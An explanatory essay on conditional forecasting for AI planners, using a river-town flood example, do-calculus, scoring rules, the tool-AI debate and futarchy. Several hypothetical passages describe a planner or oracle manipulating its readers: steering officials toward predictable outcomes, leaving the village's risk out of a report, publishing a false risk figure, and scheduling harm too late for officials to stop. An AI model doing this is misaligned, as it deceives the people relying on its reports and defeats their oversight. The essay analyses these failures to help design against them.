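# Should an AI planner predict the world with or without its own plan adopted?

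## What is the difference between forecasting with a plan and without it?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that proposes plans usually has to forecast too, because people want some idea of a plan's consequences before they agree to it. The forecast can describe any of several futures: one where people carry out the plan, one where nobody sees it or carries it out, or one where the system shows it to the people in charge and they decide what to do. The chance of a flood or a recession may differ in each, so anyone asking what will happen needs to specify which future they mean.

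Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces the difficulty to a long debate, going back to Oskar Morgenstern in 1928, over whether anyone can predict social events when a public prediction can cause or prevent them. With AI, one system may now write the plan, forecast its results, and then learn from how the forecast turned out.

Flood control is a convenient example because AI systems already plan it in simulation. In *From Rule-based to Agentic*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) put language-model agents in charge of seven pumps in a computer model of a real sewer network in eastern China. The agents read official weather warnings and started the pumps before the rain arrived. Under the city's present rule, the pumps don't start until the storage tanks fill. Over ten real rainfall events, the agents cut the volume of flooding and sewer overflow by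 69 to 91 percent compared with that rule.

### The river town

Suppose a storm that is equally likely to be severe or mild is heading for a river town. The town asks an AI system for a plan, and the system proposes opening the upstream gates early, so that water leaves the river before the peak reaches the town. Much of that water ends up near a village downstream.

Without the plan, the town floods with probability 0.40 and the village with probability 0.02. With the plan, the town's probability drops to 0.05 and the village's rises to 0.30. These probabilities already average over the severe storm and the mild one.

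Now suppose officials toss a coin to decide whether to adopt the plan, so their choice has nothing to do with the storm. A forecaster who doesn't know the result should give the town 0.225, halfway between 0.40 and 0.05, and the village 0.16. Over many such storms those figures would match the records, but they don't give the risk with the plan or the risk without it. A villager who plans around 0.16 is preparing for about half the real danger if the gates open, and for eight times the real danger if they stay shut.

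The probabilities are invented, but engineers have faced this kind of choice. In May 2011, when the Mississippi was at levels not seen since 1927, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers had to decide whether to open the Morganza Floodway, which carries river water into the Atchafalaya Basin. The Corps drew separate maps of the expected flooding with the floodway closed, at a quarter of its capacity, and at half. LSU Law's *Inundation Maps* (2011) includes all three. The Corps' New Orleans commander told the trade magazine ENR that the maps were "decision-making tools". An average of the open and closed maps, weighted by the odds that the Corps would open the floodway, would have done little to help a family decide whether to leave.

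### Four forecasts

The table gives the river town's figures. The third row assumes that officials adopt the plan half the time and that nobody reacts to it in any other way.

| Forecast | Question | Town floods | Village floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the plan | What happens if officials carry out the plan? | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Without the plan | What happens if nobody carries out the plan or sees it? | 0.40 | 0.02 |
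| Plan shown, people decide | What happens once officials have read the plan? | 0.225 | 0.16 |
| Difference | What does carrying out the plan change? | −0.35 | +0.28 |

The forecast with the plan is the one to use for judging whether the result would be tolerable. It doesn't predict whether officials will approve the plan. Climate projections are similar. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's forecasts of global temperature under different pollution scenarios. Each forecast assumes one scenario, so the panel doesn't have to guess which scenario governments will choose.

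The forecast without the plan is the baseline for measuring the plan's effects, and defining it takes more care than one might expect. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Estimated Inundation (Scenario 2)* (2011), a map of flooding with a floodway closed, carries a warning that the scenario "is not a prediction of performance". The map left out emergency barriers and any local effort to fight the flood. But Louisiana's National Guard was already building barriers in Morgan City, as ENR reported, and the governor was telling people in the threatened areas to prepare as though the water would come. The map was useful for seeing how bad things could get if the Corps left the floodway shut and residents did nothing to protect themselves, but it was a poor guess at what residents would do.

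Nobody could check that map afterwards, because the floodway did not stay closed during the 2011 flood. The flow at Baton Rouge neared 1.5 million cubic feet per second, and the Corps opened the Morganza spillway for only the second time, according to the US Geological Survey.

The third forecast, with the plan shown and people left to decide, is the only one meant to describe what will actually happen next. It therefore requires a model of the readers, including whether officials will trust the plan and whether villagers who hear about it will pile up sandbags or move out even if the gates stay shut. Changes caused by people reading the plan or its forecast are publication effects, and changes caused by carrying out the plan are execution effects. The table's third row leaves out all publication effects except the officials' decision itself. Heitzig argues that a reader needs this third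 kind of forecast because, if beliefs affect the outcome, an answer computed as if nobody would read it "describes the wrong world" once someone has read it.

Comparing the first two forecasts shows how the plan would change each place's risk. It would lower the town's risk by 35 percentage points and raise the village's by 28. Neither forecast is enough to show this by itself. For example, a village risk of 0.30 with the plan would be no objection to the plan if the village faced the same risk without it.

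### Setting a variable and seeing it

Statisticians write the forecast with the plan as P(Y | do(plan)), the probability of outcome Y if somebody carries out the plan. More generally, P(Y | do(X = x)) is the chance of Y when someone sets X to x from outside, whereas the ordinary conditional probability P(Y | X = x) is the chance of Y in cases where X turns out to equal x.

A barometer example from *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) shows the difference. Rain is more likely when the barometer reads low, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't affect the weather. The summary mistakenly gives the probability of rain after such a push as zero, when it should be the same as before the push.

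In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) defines the operation using a model in which an equation computes each variable from its causes. He replaces the equation that normally determines X with the constant x, leaves every other equation alone, and computes the probability of Y in the altered model. For the river town, this means replacing the officials' decision rule with "gates open." The storm is still equally likely to be severe or mild, and the model gives a probability of 0.05 for the town. Records of past storms in which the gates were open could give a quite different figure, since officials may open gates mainly when they expect a severe storm.

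In the same notation, the forecast without the plan is P(Y | do(no plan)), where "no plan" means that nobody adopts or sees the plan. The plan's effect is P(Y | do(plan)) − P(Y | do(no plan)). In the third forecast, somebody sets the message, so the forecast is P(Y | do(show plan)). Boeken and colleagues write P(Y | do(F)) for the closely related case in which a forecaster issues a forecast F and the world responds.

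A forecaster with a good record on ordinary storms may still misjudge the difference a plan makes. In *Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of flood-forecasting model on a simulated coastal drainage network. They ran the simulator in pairs that shared a history up to a certain moment and then differed in something such as rainfall, sea level, or gate and pump settings. They compared the change in the simulated peak with the change each model predicted. The models recovered 70 to 97 percent of the response to added rain but missed the effect of control operations, such as opening a gate. A model like that could get the town's 0.40 right for years and still give an unreliable estimate of the 0.05.

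Ordinary testing would probably not expose the fault. Each real flood happens once, under one setting of the gates, so Zheng and colleagues needed a simulator. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasts under changed conditions, points out that forecasting in general has the same problem, because checking how a forecast responds to a changed input requires outcomes under settings that somebody chose, and real data seldom include them. A simulator can supply the missing outcomes, but they are only as accurate as its model of the river.

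### Oracles and honest scores

Much of the thinking about these forecasts in AI safety concerns oracles. *Thinking inside the box* (2012) describes an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". An oracle can tell officials what would happen if they opened the gates, but it can't open them itself. The design is attractive because it leaves every action other than answering questions to humans.

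That restriction still leaves the system some influence, because officials act on what they read. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from the premise that even a perfectly confined oracle can affect the world through its answers. Which answers it has an incentive to give depends a good deal on how its designers score them.

The standard tool for scoring probabilities is a proper scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with first looking, in 1950, for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". When the score is a penalty, so that lower is better, a rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is q cannot expect a lower penalty from reporting any other number. It is strictly proper if the forecaster would expect a higher penalty from every other number.

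Brier's own rule is squared error. Let Y be 1 if the town floods and 0 if it stays dry, and let p be the reported probability. The penalty is (p − Y)². If the true probability is q, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term on the right contains p, and it is zero when p = q. The honest report therefore has the lowest expected penalty. That penalty is the second term, q(1 − q), which is the uncertainty that remains however good the forecaster is. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, also relies on this result.

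Without the plan, the town's probability of flooding is q = 0.40. Reporting 0.40 gives an expected penalty of 0.24. Reporting 0.30 raises the penalty to 0.25, and reporting a more reassuring 0.05 raises it to about 0.36. As long as the report can't affect the flood, reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty.

But a proper scoring rule does not determine which question the forecaster is answering, so the designers have to choose the question before they apply the rule. If the town pools all its storms, and officials adopt plans by coin toss, then 0.225 is the honest answer and gets the best expected score of any single number. If the town sorts the storms by what officials did, reporting 0.225 gives an expected score about 0.03 worse than reporting the right figure for either group.

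### Where usefulness and honest scoring conflict

The proof that honesty is best holds q fixed while p varies. Boeken and colleagues point out that John McCarthy made this assumption explicit in 1956, when he wrote that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) drop the assumption and study what follows when a prediction changes what it predicts. A planner's forecast is a clear example, since people ask for it to decide what to do.

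Suppose the designers score the river town's system by squared error, on the town alone, after officials have read its output. If officials leave the gates shut, even a perfect forecaster expects a penalty of 0.24. If they open the gates, the town's risk is 0.05 and the expected penalty falls by four fifths, to 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. The system therefore scores better if officials adopt its plan. If it is scored on the village alone, the incentive reverses, because the expected penalty is 0.0196 with the gates shut and 0.21 with them open. In both cases the score favours whichever decision makes the outcome easier to predict, regardless of whether the plan is good.

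A forecaster may also gain from self-fulfilling predictions, which come true because somebody made them. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a trusted system that helps bankrupt a company by predicting that its shares will be worthless within a week.

Not every forecasting system will steer its readers. The incentive to do so arises when a system is scored on outcomes that its own answers have influenced. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) distinguish predicting the effects of one's own outputs from choosing outputs for the sake of those effects, and they propose training that never rewards the second. It is harder to say whether designers can keep the two apart in a very capable system.

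The blunter remedy is to score the system only on occasions when nobody reads its answer. Its answer then can't influence officials, so the proof about honest reporting applies again. But nobody opens the gates on its advice on those occasions either. Armstrong and O'Rourke see the same limit in medicine, where asking such an oracle whether a treatment will work is informative only if doctors try the treatment when the answer stays hidden. Unless the town arranges something similar, the system is scored only on storms without the plan. It can learn the 0.40 and the 0.02 accurately, but its score will never depend on its estimate of the village's 0.30.

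## Should the forecast cover the effects of showing the plan as well as those of carrying it out?

Someone has to read a plan before anyone can carry it out, and reading it can change what people do. The question of whether an AI planner should forecast that change too came up in a 2012 debate about "tool AI". Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) explained why the charity evaluator GiveWell would not recommend donations to the institute, which worked on making very capable AI safe. One of his complaints was that the institute had neglected an obvious design, in which an AI works out what to do, tells people, and leaves them to carry it out.

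### What a tool would forecast

Karnofsky defined a tool as a system that calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data, and then summarises the calculation for the user. The summary includes what A is, "what likely intermediate outcomes it would cause", and which other actions would also give high values of P. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out A. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on things like distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings or ignore the route.

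A year earlier, in the emails that make up Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), he had sketched such a program for Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who defended the institute's work. In outline, it runs like this:

```
utility = build_utility(request from the user)
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = utility(outcome)
    if score beats the best so far: best_action = action
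report(best_action)
```

The loop evaluates possible actions without performing any. The last line opens a display, like the Google Maps route view, that breaks the action into parts and gives predictions for different times and assumptions.

This program already needs a forecast with the plan. To find the action that would maximise P, it has to estimate what P would be if somebody carried out each action, which is a prediction under do(action). If "leave the gates shut" is one of the actions, the same function also gives something close to the forecast without the plan.

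But the sketch doesn't specify what `predict` should assume has happened. For the plan "open the gates", it could assume that officials open the gates, or only that the plan appears on a screen in the town hall, and then predict what officials do next. The river town's flood risk is 0.05 under the first assumption. Under the second, it is 0.225 if officials adopt the plan half the time.

Tallinn thought most of the danger lay in this function, and called it "a rug" with all the potential issues swept under it. He worried about manipulative answers, and about an oracle with an implicit goal of maximising the probability that its answer is true. Karnofsky replied that a computer comparing several actions must be able to estimate the consequences of each without performing it, as people do. That fairly answers the fear that the calculation itself will interfere with the world, but it doesn't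 address the effects of showing the answer on the screen, a separate event that happens every time the program finishes.

### Execution and publication in the river town

Suppose 1,000 people live on the town's lowest streets. If they go by the weather alone, 700 leave before the storm and 300 stay. If they read that the gate plan cuts the flood risk to 5 percent, 100 leave and 900 stay. The expected number of people at home when the water comes in is the number who stay multiplied by the chance of a flood.

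| | Residents read no forecast | Residents read "5 percent" |
|---|---|---|
| Gates stay shut | 120 | 360 |
| Gates open | 15 | 45 |

Opening the gates without telling anyone lowers the expected number from 120 to 15, which is the execution effect. Publishing the figure as well raises the number to 45, which is a publication effect. The plan is still well worth having. But if the gates jam shut after the announcement, the town's risk goes back to 0.40 with 900 people at home, and the expected number rises to 360, three times what it would have been if nobody had heard of the plan.

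The 5 percent flood forecast is the same whether or not the planner models its readers, because people who stay at home don't make the river rise. Publication affects only the forecast of who gets hurt, so the planner needs to model its readers only when it forecasts harm to people who might act on the forecast.

Nor can the town estimate the two effects separately and add them up. Publishing the figure adds 30 people if the gates open and 240 if they stay shut. Suppose the system publishes its plan first, and officials then adopt it with probability p, whatever the storm. The expected number of people in flooded homes is

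45p + 360(1 − p),

which is below 120 only if p is more than about 0.76. If officials toss a coin, it is 202.5. Publishing a good plan would then do more harm than keeping quiet about it, while a planner that forecasts execution alone would still report 15.

Google Maps could run into a mild version of this. A side street may be the fastest route for one driver, but if the app shows it to thousands of drivers at once, it probably won't stay fast.

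### Three ways to build the planner

The simplest planner models neither the effects of showing the plan nor those of carrying it out. It might write gate schedules that resemble ones engineers have approved, or that satisfy the rules in an operating manual. It scores features of the plan and never predicts the result, so someone else has to forecast the risks to the town (0.05) and the village (0.30). Its calculations don't reward misleading anyone, but its training might. If the developers reward plans that officials like, a plan that hides the village's risk could score well in training even though the planner never predicts how officials will react.

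On the plainest reading, Karnofsky's program forecasts only the effects of carrying out the plan. In a comment under Yudkowsky (2012), *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Karnofsky described the program more exactly, basing it on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable explanation of its inputs. The program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form, and answer questions of the form "What will be its effect on ___?" Fixed routines would do the printing and answering, and no utility function would guide the wording. People would study the answers, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and then carry out the policy by other means.

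An execution-only planner, which forecasts the effects of carrying out its plan but not of showing it, still has to model people, because people operate the gates and drive the evacuation buses. In an online sketch of a planning oracle, Eli lists a model of the human separately from the simulator that makes the plans. That separation can't be complete, since a simulator that plans an evacuation needs some model of the residents. The execution-only design leaves out only how people respond to the system's own report. A counterfactual oracle, which earns its reward only when nobody reads its answer, also leaves that response out of its score.

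Officials can include some of that response in the forecast by making the announcement part of the plan. If the plan is "open the gates, and tell residents of the lowest streets to leave anyway", then the effect of the warning is an execution effect and the planner forecasts it. This fix is easy, but it covers only announcements included in the plan. The forecast still omits the reaction of residents who see the 5 percent figure in a newspaper and decide to ignore the warning.

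A planner that models both effects could fill in the whole table. The right-hand column would probably be less reliable, because it depends on how people react to a particular message. Karnofsky told Tallinn that it may be impossible to predict human actions very precisely, however intelligent the predictor is. He noted that people are much smarter than insects but still can't predict exactly what a given insect will do. The town needs only a rough estimate of how many residents will stay, which is easier than predicting what each one will do, and officials could still see from it that publishing the figure could be dangerous. The larger worry is that the planner could use its model of readers to decide what to tell them.

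### Who decides which effects to report

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, aimed much of his reply at the program's last line, `report(best_action)`. The chess computer Deep Blue can recommend a pawn move, but the full explanation for that move is a search tree containing billions of sequences of moves. A person can read only a tiny part of the tree, so something has to choose which part to show.

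The question "What will be its effect on ___?" leads to the same problem. Yudkowsky argued that people who ask it want to know about the effects they care about. In his example, two plans would get someone's grandmother out of a burning house, but one would destroy her music collection. A system without information about the music's value might describe both plans in the same words. He required that a good report never give the same description to two outcomes that people would value very differently. "The town stays dry" fails this test because it is true whether or not the village floods. A report of every change would pass, but it would include changes to the computer's own files and would never end.

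Users can decide what to ask about, but they can ask only about harms they think of. Designers can write a fixed list of topics. Such a list should work fairly well for river gates, since engineers know to check every settlement downstream, but less well for a plan unlike any they've seen. The remaining option is for the system to work out what its users care about, which Yudkowsky considered a large problem in itself in 2012. Karnofsky answered that ordinary software already handles something similar. He couldn't have understood Google Maps' internal calculations, but the route map showed him what it recommended and helped him see why.

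Language models have since shown that Karnofsky was right about a good part of this. A current model can identify, without special instruction, that people care about a flooded village or a grandmother's records, which removes much of the difficulty of working out which effects matter. Whether the system reports those effects still depends on how its developers train it to choose its reports.

Yudkowsky's argument holds up better here. He tried to restate "describe the consequences to the user" as something a programmer could write. He ended up with a system that models both the user and the world, predicts how well the user's beliefs will match the world after each possible explanation, and picks an explanation on that basis. The explanation is then an action the system chooses by its predicted effect on a person, even though the system never opens a gate.

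Aiming for accurate beliefs can be unsafe, because people act on their beliefs and can make them true. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is near and certain. The patient believes it, despairs and commits suicide, which makes the forecast true.

A planner that chooses its report for good results instead of accurate beliefs can end up favouring a false one. Suppose that publishing a flood risk of 40 percent would leave only 100 people on the river town's lowest streets. With the gates open, the expected number of people in flooded homes would be 5, compared with 45 if the planner published the honest figure of 5 percent. A planner that chose its report by this result would publish 40 percent. Residents would be safer in this storm, but after several such warnings and very few floods,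 they would have good reason to ignore the next one.

### Can the search ignore its readers?

Karnofsky argued that a tool has no reason to deceive, because it isn't instructed to maximise a parameter through its report. To test this, suppose a planner whose goal covers only the town's flood risk can write up the gate plan in two ways. Officials adopt the plan half the time if the write-up mentions the risk to the village, and 90 percent of the time if it leaves the village out.

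If the search scores what happens when officials carry out the plan, both write-ups get 0.05, and leaving out the village gains nothing. If it scores what happens when officials read the write-up, the full version gets 0.225 and the incomplete one gets

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.085.

Lower values are better, so this search ranks leaving the village out above including it. Karnofsky was therefore right about the program he had in mind. A search can rank plans without ranking its own reports as actions, just as a chess program can rank moves without considering how spectators will react.

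If an honest report and a misleading one score equally well, the search may pick either, and a mild preference for short reports would be enough to make it leave out the village. The report can also only include alternatives that the search found, and it may miss the ones officials would most like to see, such as a schedule that spares the village. As Yudkowsky pointed out, a planner can't try every possible action, so it needs shortcuts, and these affect which plans it finds.

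Even if the search ignores how a plan is presented and scores only the effects of carrying it out, it can favor a plan that people won't stop in time. Suppose officials can stop at any point, and the predictor correctly expects them to shut the gates once the village starts to flood. One schedule floods the village on the first day, so officials stop and the town loses its protection. Another delays the village's flood until the last few hours, when the town is already safe and shutting the gates no longer helps the village. The search ranks the second schedule higher because its harm arrives too late for anyone to prevent.

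The designers could tell the predictor to assume that officials follow every plan to the end. The plan that causes the late flood would then gain no advantage from the flood going unnoticed. But the forecast would describe officials who do nothing while a village floods, and it would be wrong about any plan that real officials would abandon halfway.

A planner could account for how readers will react to its report, as Heitzig recommends, and still follow Bengio and colleagues' rule against rewarding a predictor for influencing them. In the river town, the system could first choose the plan and write the report under rules that ignore readers' reactions, including a rule that every report must give the village's risk. It could then forecast what happens if residents read that report, and give officials the 45 and the 360 before anything goes to the newspapers. Officials could add an evacuation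 order or hold the figure back until the gates are open. But if they keep asking for new wordings until the forecast looks good, they will be doing by hand the search over reports that the design was meant to avoid.

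## Is a plan's adoption evidence about the world or a change made to it?

So far the river town's officials have decided by coin toss, or with the same probability whatever the weather, but real officials look at the radar first. When they open the gates, they change the river, and their decision is also evidence of a severe storm to anyone who can't see the radar. "The chance of a flood if officials adopt the plan" can therefore treat adoption only as a change to the river or also as evidence about the storm, and the two figures can be far apart.

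### Two answers from the same records

Suppose the town has records of 2,000 past storms, half severe and half mild. Its engineers opened the gates in 90 percent of the severe storms and 10 percent of the mild ones.

| Storm | Gates | Number of storms | Floods in town | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Open | 900 | 81 | 0.09 |
| Severe | Shut | 100 | 70 | 0.70 |
| Mild | Open | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
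| Mild | Shut | 900 | 90 | 0.10 |

The town flooded in 82 of the 1,000 storms with the gates open and in 160 of the 1,000 with them shut. Anyone who saw only those totals would conclude that opening the gates cuts the risk of flooding by about half, from 0.16 to 0.082.

In fact it cuts the risk by seven eighths. The next storm is equally likely to be severe or mild, and opening the gates won't change which it is, so each kind of storm gets a weight of one half:

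P(flood | do(open)) = 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.05

P(flood | do(shut)) = 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.40

The totals in the records use the same four risks with different weights:

P(flood | open) = 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.082

P(flood | shut) = 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.16

The gates were open mostly during severe storms and shut mostly during mild ones, which makes opening them look less useful than it is. Statisticians call severity a confounder because it affects both the decision to open the gates and the flood.

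Confounding can even reverse the apparent effect. If opening the gates only halved the risk in each kind of storm, to 0.35 and 0.05, the records would show floods in 32 percent of storms with open gates and 16 percent with shut gates, so opening the gates would seem to double the risk.

The town can correct for this only because it recorded how severe each storm was. If the engineers had acted on an unrecorded phone call from upstream, the table would have two rows instead of four, and no amount of data of the same kind would supply the other two.

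A resident who hears that the gates are open, and knows nothing else about the weather, should still expect a flood with probability 0.082, because the engineers' decision is good evidence of a severe storm. An official who is deciding whether to open the gates, and has no radar either, should use 0.05. If the engineers start following an AI planner that opens the gates in every storm, open gates will no longer be evidence that a storm is severe, and the resident should use 0.05 too.

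### Sequence models and their own actions

An AI system trained to continue records can confuse these figures when it forecasts the results of its own decisions. Language models are sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones. Developers can turn such a model into an agent by having it predict an expert's next action and then take that action. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a game with two boxes to show how this goes wrong.

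One box holds a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not of what the expert knew. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

Then the model plays by itself. It picks box 1 at random, and since everyone in its records who opened box 1 found a prize, it predicts a prize with certainty. It would be just as certain if it had picked box 2. The true chance is one half:

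P(prize | box 1) = 1, but P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2.

The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the expert knew where it was. The model was guessing, so it is mistaken if it treats its own choice as evidence. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

Their remedy is to treat the model's own past actions as interventions. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the observed result. After watching an expert, the model should update its probabilities by the usual rule:

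P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The middle term is the chance that an expert who knew θ would choose a. When the model chose the action itself, it should drop that term:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The model still learns from what happened after it acted, but it learns nothing from the fact that it acted.

Leaving out the correction does more harm over many rounds. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent, and the expert pulls the best arm 60 percent of the time and each other arm 10 percent. Suppose the model tries arm 3 first and wins nothing. If it treats its own pull as an expert's, its probability that arm 3 is best rises from 0.20 to 0.33, because the pull counts as stronger evidence for the arm than the loss does against it. If it drops the middle term, the probability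 falls to about 0.08. In the published runs of twenty pulls, two of the three that used the uncorrected rule mostly repeated a poor arm, while all three that used the corrected rule were mostly pulling the best arm by the end. Six runs are too few to measure how often this happens, but they match the predictions from the formulas.

A planner trained on the river town's logs could make the same error if the logs left out the radar. After writing "open the gates", it would treat the storm as severe with probability 0.9, although its evidence supports only 0.5. It would forecast a flood risk of 0.082 and might call out emergency crews because it took its own order as evidence of a severe storm.

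Ortega and colleagues propose a way to train a model to avoid this error. The model predicts the expert's action and then takes its own, after which the expert reveals what they would have done. The score depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action, regardless of what the model did. This requires an expert who knows the hidden fact and is available throughout training. Old records can't replace the expert, because they don't show what would have happened after the model departed from the expert's actions. They leave training from records alone as an open problem. They also note that the error becomes negligible when the model's observations already reveal the hidden fact. A planner that has the radar image learns nothing about the storm from its own decision, so conditioning and intervening give the same answer.

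Later work found an easier remedy, which is to train the model further on its own attempts. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) tests this in a padlock game with 15 switches. The correct setting of the last five changed from game to game, and only the expert knew it. A model trained on expert games predicted that the lock would open once it had set those switches, although it was guessing. After further training on its own games, the model predicted much more accurately whether its guesses would work. A measure of the gap between its predictions and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18, while its success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent.

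Current chat models get a lot of further training after they learn to predict text, so the 2021 analysis may describe them less well. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that this training teaches models to distinguish their own text from other text. They measured entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few possible next words. Chat models' entropy was three to four times lower when they continued their own text than when they continued other text. Before chat training, Llama-3.1-70B had about the same entropy on its chat-trained version's replies as on other models' replies.

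A model that recognises its own text could discount it as evidence, but the experiments didn't test whether models do so. Self-delusion would also produce greater confidence. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model that doesn't know who wrote a paper guesses "Maxwell", reads its guess back as part of the text, and becomes surer that Maxwell wrote it.

### Mistaking luck for skill

Another way to get a plan from a sequence model is to ask what people did when things went well. The Decision Transformer, a 2021 design, trains on past attempts labelled with the total reward each one earned. The user enters a high reward, and the model fills in the actions that usually went with it.

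The river town's records show that it stayed dry in 918 storms with the gates open and 840 with them shut. Most of those 840 storms were mild. A model without radar data that copies what engineers did when the town stayed dry would open the gates only 52 percent of the time.

Luck can cause a similar error even when the records leave nothing out. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a game with one safe action, which always pays 1, and two gambles. One gamble pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. Past players chose among the three actions equally often. Among the players who ended up with exactly 1, two thirds had taken the safe action and one third had taken that gamble and won. A model asked for a reward of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average reward is

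(1/3) × (−2.5) + (2/3) × 1 = −0.17.

More data won't help, because the model has learned the proportions correctly. When it selects past games by their result, it leaves out every game in which the same gamble lost. Paster and colleagues proved that this kind of model can reliably reach a goal only if selecting games that reached that goal doesn't change the odds of the environment's responses.

Their fix, ESPER, sorts past games into groups so that knowing a game's group doesn't help predict the environment's next move. It then labels every game with the average reward of its group, so lucky and unlucky gambles get the same label. In the gambling game, ESPER earned the maximum of 1.0, while the Decision Transformer averaged −0.02. In Connect Four against an opponent that moved partly at random, ESPER scored 0.99 and the Decision Transformer scored 0.80.

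*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in 2022 that asking for a high reward finds the best policy only under strict conditions, including an environment with almost no randomness. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gave a more favourable result for models that learn from attempts marked only as successes or failures: exactly copying the actions from successful attempts can't lower the success rate. When the method fails, it fails by barely changing the policy. With two slot-machine arms that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time, one round of copying raises the success rate from 50 percent to only 50.005 percent.

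Russo's guarantee is compatible with the gambling example. The model's chance of getting exactly 1 rises from one half to five sixths. Its average reward is still negative because "getting exactly 1" was a poor substitute for earning as much as possible, and Russo warns about such targets.

The guarantee also assumes that the people in the records acted only on information the model has. The river town's engineers had radar. The town flooded in 12 percent of storms when they made the decisions, but it would flood in 22 percent if a model without radar copied their successes.

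### Markets that forecast "if the policy is adopted"

People can make the same mistake when they use markets to choose policies. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a system of government called futarchy, in which traders bet on some measure of welfare under each policy and the government adopts the policy with the higher price. If the government doesn't adopt a policy, the market refunds all bets about it.

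In 2025 the blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that conditional prediction markets estimate P(A | B), when the decision needs P(A | do(B)). *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a post from 2015, had already made the general point. Dynomight's main example was a market on Tesla's share price if the board fires Elon Musk. Traders might think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but also have heard a rumour that the chair of the board wants to ruin Musk. If she fired him, the rumour would seem true, and she might go on to damage Tesla itself. The price "if fired" could therefore be low even though firing Musk would help the company.

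The traders in this story made no mistake. Traders who knew the river town's records but couldn't see the radar would likewise be right to price a flood at 0.082 if the engineers open the gates and 0.16 if they don't.

Letting the market make the decision prevents a chair or engineer from acting on private information, but Dynomight argued, using an example with two coins, that the market can still choose the worse option. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Whichever coin has the higher price gets flipped, and bets on the other are refunded. Coin A is the better choice, but traders should pay more for B because if they learn it is the tails coin, its price will collapse and they will get their money back. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* recounts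 that Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, set up this market and traders bid B far above A.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agreed that both the theory and the experiment were right about the coins. He argued that the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information then arrives, and somebody uses that information to decide. In Bailey's market, the organisers revealed coin B's true nature a day before the close, and by the close the prices were accurate. Hanson advises letting people with inside information trade, announcing decisions just before making them, and including "wait" as an option when the timing is uncertain. In the river town, this would mean publishing the radar image and deciding as soon as trading stops. In a severe storm, the prices would then be 0.09 and 0.70, which are the true risks under each decision.

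A commenter on Dynomight's post argued that a market may still pick the best option even though its prices for unlikely options are unreliable. Suppose a market on cancer treatments includes "cut off the left leg", which is right only if a test returns a rare result. Traders can safely overpay for it while it is unlikely to be chosen, because they will probably be refunded. Once the price rises enough that the treatment might be chosen, overpaying becomes expensive.

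*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* disputes even that. It imagines a proposal to build a bronze bull in Times Square, which would waste half a billion dollars. If traders expect the market to approve the bull only when the economy is strong, approval becomes a sign of a strong economy. Traders then put a high price on welfare if the bull is approved, and it gets built. The traders' own scattered knowledge of the economy causes the confounding, so no outsider with secret information is needed. The argument works if traders share that expectation, but there is little evidence of how often they would. The article's main real example is a set of markets at Ford on possible car features, where traders overpriced the less promising ones. The researchers who studied those markets learned that Ford may have cancelled some of them, so the overpricing could have other explanations.

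Confounding is also easy to miss in ordinary market commentary. *From prediction markets to decision markets and beyond* (2026) used price movements to estimate that a candidate named Platner was lowering the Democrats' chance of winning an election by about 10 percentage points. It acknowledged that this figure assumes the news mainly changed the odds of his dropping out and did not separately change the party's prospects.

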